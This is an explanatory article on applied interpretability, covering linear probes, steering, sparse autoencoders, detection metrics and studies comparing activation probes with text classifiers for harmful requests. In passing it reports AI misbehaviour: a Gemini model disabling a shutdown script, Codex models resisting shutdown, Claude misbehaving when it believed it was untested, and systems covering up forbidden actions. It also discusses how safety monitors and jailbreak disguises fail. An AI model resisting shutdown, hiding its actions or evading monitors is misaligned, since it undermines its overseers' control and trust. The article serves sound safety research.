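# Applied interpretability: using a model's internal states for safety tasks

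## Basic tools for reading a model's internal states

Applied interpretability means reading or changing an AI model's internal states to do a concrete safety task, such as spotting a dangerous request or finding out why a model misbehaves. Internal states are the numbers a model computes between receiving input text and producing output text.

Suppose a user asks Gemini, Google's language model, how to carry out an SQL injection, a way of breaking into a database by typing commands into a web form. Before answering, the model processes the question and computes a long list of numbers for each piece of the text. A small classifier uses those numbers to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set level, the system can block the answer or send the request for closer review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind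 developed such classifiers to detect requests that would help a cyberattack. The company now runs them in public versions of Gemini. These requests are hard to detect because innocent questions look so similar. A student asking how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same words as an attacker would.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using the tokens that came before. The list that a layer produces for a token is called an activation. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream, the running representation that each layer adds to and passes on. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, so a 50-token prompt produces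 4,000 activations, one for each token at each layer.

An activation of 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Researchers have often found that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Texts that involve the concept lie further along that direction than texts that do not, as Scottish towns mostly lie further north than English ones. The classic example comes from older language models, which assigned a list of numbers to each word. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives an arrow that also leads, roughly, from "king" to "queen".

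The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to take it for granted. The strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute, and evidence for one concept in one model does not settle whether the same holds for other concepts or models. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones with an accuracy of only 62 to 75%, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece". The main mathematical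 arguments for linearity apply only to a model's last layer, whereas safety classifiers mostly use a layer nearer the middle, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular direction has to find and test it.

Most single neurons, meaning single positions in the list, do not stand for single concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and also to pictures of cars. A widely held explanation is superposition. A model needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but if the angles may be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. The model can therefore spread each concept over many neurons and still keep the concepts mostly separate. This causes some interference, since a strong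 signal along one direction shows up faintly along others.

### A linear probe, step by step

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once.

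The work starts with prompts labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The number needed varies widely. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gets a usable direction from 100 of each, while Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain instructions for biological weapons. The choice of examples also matters, because training will pick up any difference between the two groups. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted a probe to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. GPT-4o's first prompts relied too heavily on particular words, so they changed the procedure and filtered out examples whose label could be guessed from words such as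 "minor" or "trivial". Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in their training data for a similar reason.

Next the researchers run every prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, which they have to search for. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and layer 20 for high stakes. The paper suggests that the more complex properties take shape in later layers.

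A model produces a list of activations for each token in a prompt, but the probe needs a single list, so the simplest design averages the lists over all tokens. This works well when the evidence is spread throughout the text, as evidence of high stakes is. A probe on the last token did better on Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where the honest and sycophantic replies differ only near the end. Averaging can also dilute the signal from a short harmful passage in a very long prompt, a weakness that other probe designs try to fix.

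Call the averaged activation x. The probe has one weight for every number in x, together written w, and one further number b, the bias. Its score is

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where w·x means "multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results", and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists of choosing w and b. Each harmful prompt incurs a penalty of −ln p and each harmless one a penalty of −ln(1 − p), so a score far on the wrong side costs much more than a score near the middle. An optimisation routine adjusts w and b until the total penalty is as small as it can make it. The language model's own weights stay as they are. The penalty has no local dips in which the search could get stuck, which is one attraction of so simple a classifier.

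In a simplified example with three numbers per activation, a prompt's three tokens have activations (3, −2, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 0.5), which average to x = (2, −1, 0.5). If training has produced w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, then w·x = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Adding b gives 1, so the prompt's score is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. For another prompt, with the average (0.4, 1, 1.2), w·x + b = 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.2 − 1 = −1.1, and the score is about 0.25. During training, the score of 0.73 would have given a loss of 0.31 if the prompt was harmful and 1.31 if it was harmless.

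The last step is to set a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 flags the prompt that scored 0.73 but not the other, while 0.9 flags neither. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake matters to the operator, which studying the model can't determine. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks, and 25 times as much as false alarms on harmless security questions. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* starts from a tolerable error rate and sets the threshold so that 1% of a pool of 10,000 harmless prompts score above it.

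A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's unsolved problems, because probes detect correlations, and something that correlates with harm may stop doing so when the inputs change.

### Difference in means, steering and sparse autoencoders

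One way of finding a direction needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the harmful prompts, average those of the harmless prompts, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the averages are (2, −1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), the direction θ is (1.5, −1, 0), and a new prompt's score is θ·x. This difference-in-means direction usually differs from the weights w of a trained probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why with a hypothetical case in which truth has one direction and an unrelated feature has another, not quite at right angles to it. Training tilts w away from the unrelated feature because this separates true statements from false ones more cleanly. The difference in means still points along truth. On this account, w can be the better detector, while θ is the better guess at the direction the model itself uses.

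Steering tests that guess, and it is also a tool in its own right. During a run, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at some layer, h′ = h + αd, without changing the model's weights. The remaining layers then compute from the altered activations. Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to false statements in LLaMA-2-13B and measured how far the model's preference for the word TRUE over FALSE moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as firmly as it does true ones. With one set of training statements, the difference in means scored 0.85 and the trained probe's direction scored 0.33. *MURANO* (2026) repeated the difference-in-means experiment and obtained 0.88. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap between the two directions was narrower, with 0.81 for the difference in means and 0.61 for the probe.

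Bajwa and Poesio also found that, for deception and high stakes, trained probes were better for detection and differences in means were better for steering. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, perhaps because of how the data were built. Their results also give a reason for caution about steering in general. On real conversations, strongly steering the model towards "high stakes" moved its yes-or-no verdict on a transcript by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes cases. The same steering hardly changed the replies the model wrote. Another language model scored them from 1 to 10 for high-stakes behaviour, and the average was 2.38, against 1.67 without steering. Strong steering often made the text less coherent. Interference is one possible cause, since, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out, a direction estimated from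 a limited set of examples may include other factors that happened to occur with the target.

Unlike the methods above, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to name the concept first. It is a separate network that learns, without labels, to represent activations as combinations of a few parts. An encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, for example with z = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_d·z + b_d. Training penalises both the difference between h and ĥ and activity in z, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one token. The entries are called features, and each has its own direction, a column of W_d. To label a feature, people look at the texts that activate it most strongly, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, or change its value and observe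 how the model behaves. For example, one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model's answers focused more on the bridge. A label is still a hypothesis about a feature, and controlled comparisons are needed to establish whether features make better detectors than an ordinary probe.

### Rivals that see only text

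A black-box baseline is a simpler detection method that uses only text. An internal method is worth using if it detects more than this baseline, or as much for less money. The easiest baseline to set up is a prompted classifier, a language model given the user's request and an instruction to judge it. Kramár and colleagues attach the request to a fixed detection prompt and extract the verdict from the reply. McKenzie and colleagues got frequent refusals with a similar approach, so they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two ready-made continuations, one calling the request high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes.

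A fine-tuned text classifier takes more work. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final part of a language model, which turns activations into words, with a linear classifier and trained the whole network on labelled examples. The result is like a probe on the last layer of a second model, except that training changes all of that model's weights.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that searches this reasoning for signs of trouble. It depends on the model writing out its actual reasoning, and Bajwa and Poesio cite evidence that written reasoning does not always match the computation behind an answer. Operators can combine chain-of-thought monitors with classifiers that read a model's activations. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI applies activation classifiers to every token its models produce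 and passes anomalies to automated investigators that examine the reasoning and tool use.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses activations the model already computes to answer the user. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe adds about 8,000 multiplications per token. A separate classifier with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion, a million times as many, which is consistent with the six-orders-of-magnitude saving McKenzie and colleagues report. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running it. For a probe, they use an illustrative figure of 0.1% because Anthropic keeps the real one confidential.

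Only whoever runs the model can save compute by reusing its activations, since an outside auditor with only chat access can't see them. A probe is also specific to the model and layer it was trained on, so a new model generally needs a new probe, while a prompted classifier can be used unchanged.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector screens 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, with these results:

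| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, here 43/100, or 43%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, here 100/10,000, or 1%. McKenzie and colleagues measured these same two rates for their best probe on high-stakes conversations; the best text-only method caught 55% at the same false positive rate. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, 100 of the 143 flags in the table are false alarms, because harmless prompts are so much more common. The proportion of false alarms would be higher in real traffic, where attacks are rarer still. An operator can tolerate this if a flag only triggers a second check, but hardly if it cuts off the user.

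Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

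The AUROC weights all false positive rates equally, including those no operator would use. McKenzie and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.3-70B has an average AUROC of about 0.92, which suggests much better performance than its true positive rate of 43%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

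## What counts as applied interpretability

Most research on the internals of language models has aimed to understand them. Bereska and Gavves define mechanistic interpretability, the best-known branch of the field, as reverse engineering, which means working out which algorithms a trained network runs and restating them in terms people can follow. Applied interpretability starts from a practical task, and the understanding it involves may be partial. Researchers disagree about how much understanding is required. Some count any safety work that uses activations, and even some safety work that doesn't, while others require a person to understand what the activations mean.

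### The demand for a benefit

People were calling for interpretability research to show that it was useful before the current labels existed. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier online debate, one participant hoped for projects that work out why models refuse requests or invent facts, and then use the explanation to change that behaviour. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks asks researchers to test their methods by finding tasks on which those methods beat ones that don't use interpretability "in a fair fight".

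Marks worries that a finding may be an illusion. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a photo that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In a photo of a bird, they pick out the outline, eye and beak. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed that the technique gives equally convincing pictures for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A finding may also be true but too small to matter. Marks writes that neuroscientists have probably learned things relevant to making a truth serum, but knows of no serum based on neuroscience that works better than alcohol.

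A finding is less likely to be faulty if it lets researchers do something nobody else can do. To count as applied interpretability, the work must have a goal that doesn't mention interpretability, so "make the model more honest" qualifies and "explain how the model produces honest answers" doesn't. A new technique for honesty would have to compete with telling the model to be honest, putting honest examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on the same data.

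Marks's work shows how hard this standard is to meet. The task was to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using examples in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier trained normally on these examples learns to recognise gender. Marks and colleagues developed a technique called SHIFT, which finds the internal units that seem to track gender and switches them off. The resulting classifier recognised professions, although it had never seen a biography of a male nurse. Marks later learned that a much simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training, works about as well. Marks worries that SHIFT is only "fancy token deletion", and will keep worrying until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails.

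The rules of this contest also barred collecting new data. Without that rule, a developer could generate biographies of male nurses, and Marks accepts that this would beat SHIFT. Marks thinks restricted contests, even on toy problems, are enough to show that a finding is real. A company deciding whether to run a method needs more evidence, because it can use whatever works. Hadas Orgad and colleagues address a question closer to the company's in a position paper that proposes "actionability" as a core criterion for judging interpretability research. In a checklist, they ask researchers to state which decisions their findings would enable, then carry out the proposed action themselves and demonstrate its effects.

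### Practical, applied and pragmatic

Marks calls such work practical interpretability, a term from a talk given in August 2024. Google DeepMind used "applied" as a team name in 2025, when it advertised for researchers and engineers in *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for applied interpretability research*. The phrase "applied mechanistic interpretability" was already in use, but mostly for other kinds of work. The team's goal was to make methods based on model internals "a standard tool to make production LLMs safer". It started within Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team, with one researcher, Arthur Conmy, and a first recruit. Recruits could expect to spend half their time on new research and half on implementing known methods. One planned job was to help build probes for detecting cyberattack misuse, the kind of classifier that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini.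 If an internal method couldn't beat a measure as simple as rewriting the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the team would drop the problem and publicise the limitation.

The advertisement also addresses the objection that probing isn't really interpretability. Most definitions of interpretability involve translating a model's concepts into human ones, whereas a probe produces only a score. The team replied that it did not want to confine itself to any definition and would work on anything that uses a model's weights and activations. It added that a probe can still be a better choice than a more accurate classifier made by fine-tuning the model, because fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour and a probe does not.

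*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (Marks, 2025) defines interpretability as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation". This definition excludes a probe used only as a classifier, because people can act on its score without understanding anything about the model. It also excludes chain-of-thought monitoring, which doesn't examine the internal computation.

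This definition reflects a view about where interpretability can outperform ordinary machine learning. Ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing faults that people can see in a model's outputs, because they can collect examples, grade them and train the model on the grades. Marks expects interpretability to do worse on such problems, including sycophancy, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and most classification. It has a better chance where this method fails. For instance, a coding model's internal states may represent that it is cheating even when the cheating is too subtle for reviewers to notice. In other cases, nobody can collect the data that would expose the fault. Marks imagines two models that behave identically on every input anyone can think of testing, one because it is well-behaved and the other because it is waiting for a chance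 to seize power. Only the second is considering whether it is being tested, and researchers might be able to detect that in its activations.

Google DeepMind instead widened the field. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that the whole mechanistic interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. Their new scope, "mechanistic OR interpretability", covers any use of a model's internals, even if the aim isn't to understand the model, and any attempt to understand a model, even without using internals. They had once assumed that working with internals was inherently more rigorous, but experience changed their minds.

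Nanda and colleagues distinguish applied interpretability from pragmatic interpretability. An applied project aims to accomplish a present-day task, such as monitoring for misuse, while a pragmatic project uses a present-day task to measure progress towards a goal that concerns future, much more capable AI. Under this distinction, the same probe could belong to either kind of project, depending on why someone built it.

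### Three test cases

The practical difference between the definitions shows in three common safety methods.

| | Nanda and colleagues | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for harmful requests | Included, because it uses internals | Excluded if people use only the score |
| Steering away the belief of being tested | Included, because it uses internals | Included, if it relies on knowing what the model represents |
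| Reading the chain of thought | Included, because it aims at understanding | Excluded, because it uses only text |

Marks's verdict on the probe depends on how people use it. If an engineer finds that a probe's direction partly tracks the word "attack" and removes that component, the engineer is relying on an understanding of the model, even though the probe is still the same kind of object. Marks's prediction that ordinary machine learning will build better classifiers is about accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a probe that is slightly less accurate but uses far less compute.

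The steering case comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting a direction for "this is a test" brought out misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. Nanda and colleagues include it in their field but say that it isn't interpretability, since the researchers used internals mainly to control the model. Marks lists a very similar problem as a good one for interpretability: making a model believe that an opportunity to misbehave is real when nobody can build a convincing fake. This requires knowing that the model represents the possibility of a trap and acts on it. Nanda and colleagues use "interpretability" for work whose purpose is understanding, while Marks uses it for work whose method depends on understanding.

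A Google DeepMind investigation shows why the team wanted to include the chain of thought. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the apparent self-preservation was confusion about two instructions it couldn't both follow, and that it sometimes put the maths first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there because they didn't need to examine activations. Later work by Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation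 may not apply to every model.

This was useful safety research, but classing it as interpretability makes it harder to judge whether internal methods are worth the effort. Reading the chain of thought is one of the easier alternatives that internal methods need to outperform. If it also counts as interpretability, the field gets credit regardless of which method works better.

### Proxy tasks

Under any of these definitions, researchers need to know whether they are making progress, but the goals they care most about are hard to measure. For example, nobody can yet test a detector on a future model that is secretly plotting against its developers. Nanda and colleagues call a goal like detecting such a model a North Star, and recommend pairing it with a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. They suggest that researchers first ask whether success on the proxy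 task would convince them that they had come closer to the real goal.

The team learned this from its own mistakes. For much of 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately a few active features could rebuild an activation. After six months the scores had improved, but the researchers hardly knew more about whether the features were useful. They learned far more by trying the features on practical tasks, and the largely disappointing results led them to give the technique a lower priority. A proxy task can be an engineering problem, but it can also be a prediction that follows from an explanation, such as that changing one thing inside the model will have a particular effect on its answers.

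The team also asks researchers to try prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought before they invent anything new. Researchers may explore out of curiosity for a limited period, typically about two weeks, and should then look for a proxy task that their discovery helps with. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more relaxed about this, following its curiosity until it understands what is going on and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. Nanda and colleagues consider Lindsey's team unusually successful, but doubt that most of their readers could safely copy its approach.

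One danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies strategically. This problem has already come up in one well-regarded proxy task, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. The players had a data set that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so several solutions were little more than elaborate text searches, which might not help find a real hidden goal.

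Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers keep asking what the proxy metric would miss, test on different data, and change the task when it no longer tracks the goal. They also question the steering result this way. If the direction for "this is a test" also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour that it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened, but they say researchers must check for it. Such checks can catch a bad proxy, but they still depend on researchers' judgement about a goal that nobody can measure, which is the difficulty proxy tasks were meant to reduce.

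*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post written in reply, argues that the approach selects for projects that beat a baseline, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Internal methods require extra work, and researchers then judge them against black-box methods that don't. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

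The blog post's main example is the natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the two train together. The blog post criticizes the method because nobody can trace which part of the activation produced which part of the description, and because the describing model can make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and they confirmed their case studies with independent methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The tool therefore passes a proxy task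 without explaining how the model works, which is a failure only if the goal was an explanation rather than a lead that an investigator could follow up.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the leading advocate of breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that the team's priorities have changed substantially over the past year, and that it now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

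Part of the reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read text may catch less. Anthropic also has more incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and which features of the situation drove its decision. The team's two main applied projects are therefore detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

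Google DeepMind's reasons had more to do with the methods' shortcomings. Its researchers wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning large models acting in complex environments with long chains of thought (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Lindsey's case rests on growing demand for what internal methods might provide. The two explanations are compatible. If both are right, developers most need the tools in the settings where they have worked least well.

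### The case for reverse engineering

Neither company argues that research into complete understanding should stop. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". One reason for pessimism is that larger sparse autoencoders keep revealing concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some tidy structure, which explains the successes so far, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress.

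A commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues replied that nobody can plan a major breakthrough by starting from its uses. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argued, could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda and colleagues grant that the first commenter's argument might be right, and say that members of their team disagree with one another about how much weight to give it. They want some of the field to continue basic science, but think the next researcher to choose a project should usually choose a pragmatic one, because curiosity already draws so many people to basic research.

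Estimates of the field's size give this some support. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* page estimates 100 to 200 for reverse engineering. Both estimates predate Anthropic's announcement, and the larger field isn't necessarily overcrowded.

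In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that reverse engineering may be easier than it looked. The essay disputes the theory of superposition, which holds that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of the early evidence for superposition came from an image model called InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons to ordinary design faults and weak tools.

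Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of the neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) had one main function, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to do unrelated things expanded from a single use. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

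Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the percentages hold up, a list of what each neuron responds to does not yet explain how billions of calculations produce a decision. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about possibly acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

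Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome any method, however complex, that demonstrably works on an important proxy task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) put readable neurons to this kind of test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked neurons in open models by what makes them fire and how they affect the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a trained classifier. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

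## Controlled comparisons on harmful requests

Harmful requests are convenient for comparing internal methods with text-only ones because a developer can run both on the same labelled prompts, count the mistakes and measure the computation each uses. In 2025, simple probes did about as well as small or medium-sized text classifiers while adding almost no computation, but the strongest text classifiers still did better. In November 2026, a probe trained on far more data did better than large prompted models at some tasks and worse at others. The strength of this evidence depends on which methods the researchers compared and how many false alarms they allowed.

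### What a fair comparison needs

Detectors should be compared on the same test prompts. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a classifier that reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B gets an F1 score of 82.7 on BeaverTails, a public safety benchmark. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct.) The paper also lists scores from 84.4 to 89.9 for the text classifiers BeaverDam, MD-Judge and WildGuard, each with 7 billion weights, but it takes those scores from another team's work. Small differences in the choice or labelling of test cases could explain the two-point gap between the activation classifier and WildGuard. An F1 score also reflects a single threshold, so it doesn't show whether the detectors raised equally many false alarms.

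The harmful and harmless prompts in a test should differ only in harmfulness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe on an early layer that separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, but its AUROC was only 0.643 on harmful and harmless prompts from a single benchmark. The probe was mostly detecting topics, so a test with harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another could have made it look like a good safety monitor.

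Comparing a probe with a classifier that only counts words is a simple check for this kind of mistake. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), simple methods that count short sequences of words detected malicious inputs about as well as probes did, which suggests that the probes had learned trigger words and phrasing. In contrast, McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe for high-stakes conversations did far better than a word-frequency classifier on conversations from outside sources. But word counts alone correctly classified 88.9% of their synthetic training examples, so testing only on more synthetic text of the same kind might have hidden most of the probe's advantage.

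Detectors that use a model's internal states should be compared with strong text-only classifiers. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that in early 2025 tests, general-purpose language models told only to classify a prompt as harmful or benign outperformed specialised filters on the market. Two of those filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines signals from several internal layers. It clearly outperformed the leading open-source guard models, which are language models specialised in classifying harmful text, and had 250 times fewer trainable parameters. This is useful to anyone who would otherwise install a guard model, but a well-prompted general-purpose model may be harder to beat. The parameter count also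 includes only the parameters adjusted in training, and the detector still needs the activations of a full language model.

Another reason to require a fine-tuned text classifier is that a probe learns from labelled examples, while a prompted classifier gets only an instruction. If the probe performs better, its advantage may come entirely from the examples rather than the activations. Fine-tuning a text classifier on the same examples tests this.

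The comparison should also include how much computation each method uses. A commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* pointed out that using a model to monitor its own conversations roughly doubles the computation, which matters a lot to a company that has to screen every query.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 harmless conversations. Only about 9% of its alarms are correct, even though both rates look excellent. If the false positive rate rises to 1%, there are about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms are correct. Raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% would add just five correct alarms.

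Detectors have to work at very low false positive rates, so researchers should compare them at those rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and found that linear probes were competitive with fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

Ordinary AUROC barely reflects differences in this region. If two detectors perform identically except at false positive rates between 0.1% and 1%, where one catches 80% of attacks and the other 40%, their AUROCs differ by only 0.0036, because the 0.4 gap spans just 0.009 of the horizontal axis. Most researchers would call that a tie, but an operator who can't accept more than 1% false alarms would catch twice as many attacks with the better detector.

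In the log-space AUROC that Cunningham and colleagues use, false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% take up half the axis, so the same two detectors differ by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1. Comparing true positive rates at a single false positive rate would also show the difference, but Cunningham and colleagues found single points too noisy. With 5,000 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 0.1% means five prompts, so the threshold depends on the few that happen to score highest.

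### Reusing Claude's representations

A 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham and colleagues meets most of these conditions. They wanted to detect requests for help with biological weapons by reusing computation already done by the main model, the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. For comparison, they fine-tuned smaller models from the same family as classifiers, using the same 70,000 or so synthetic prompts. Running these classifiers took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as running the main model. They also tried asking the main model whether a prompt was harmful.

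The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous biology questions disguised, for example, with a cipher or a jailbreak template, and some of the disguises were not in the training data. The other 2,500 came from people hired or invited to attack an earlier defence, and had drawn a harmful answer from the model. Many of the harmless prompts only sounded dangerous, so false positive rates should be higher in the test than in ordinary traffic.

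The researchers tried three kinds of probe. The mean probe scores the average activation. The moving-average probe uses the same trained weights but scores each token separately, keeps a running average and reports its highest value:

EMA_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × EMA_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t. The suffix probe adds a paragraph to the end of the prompt asking whether the conversation contains information that enables biological harm, then reads the activation of the last token. A fourth method goes beyond probing. It retrains a copy of the main model's last layer to finish the suffix with "harmful" or "not", and leaves the original layer alone.

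| Method | Extra computation (% of main model) | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1 | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About level with the 25% classifier |

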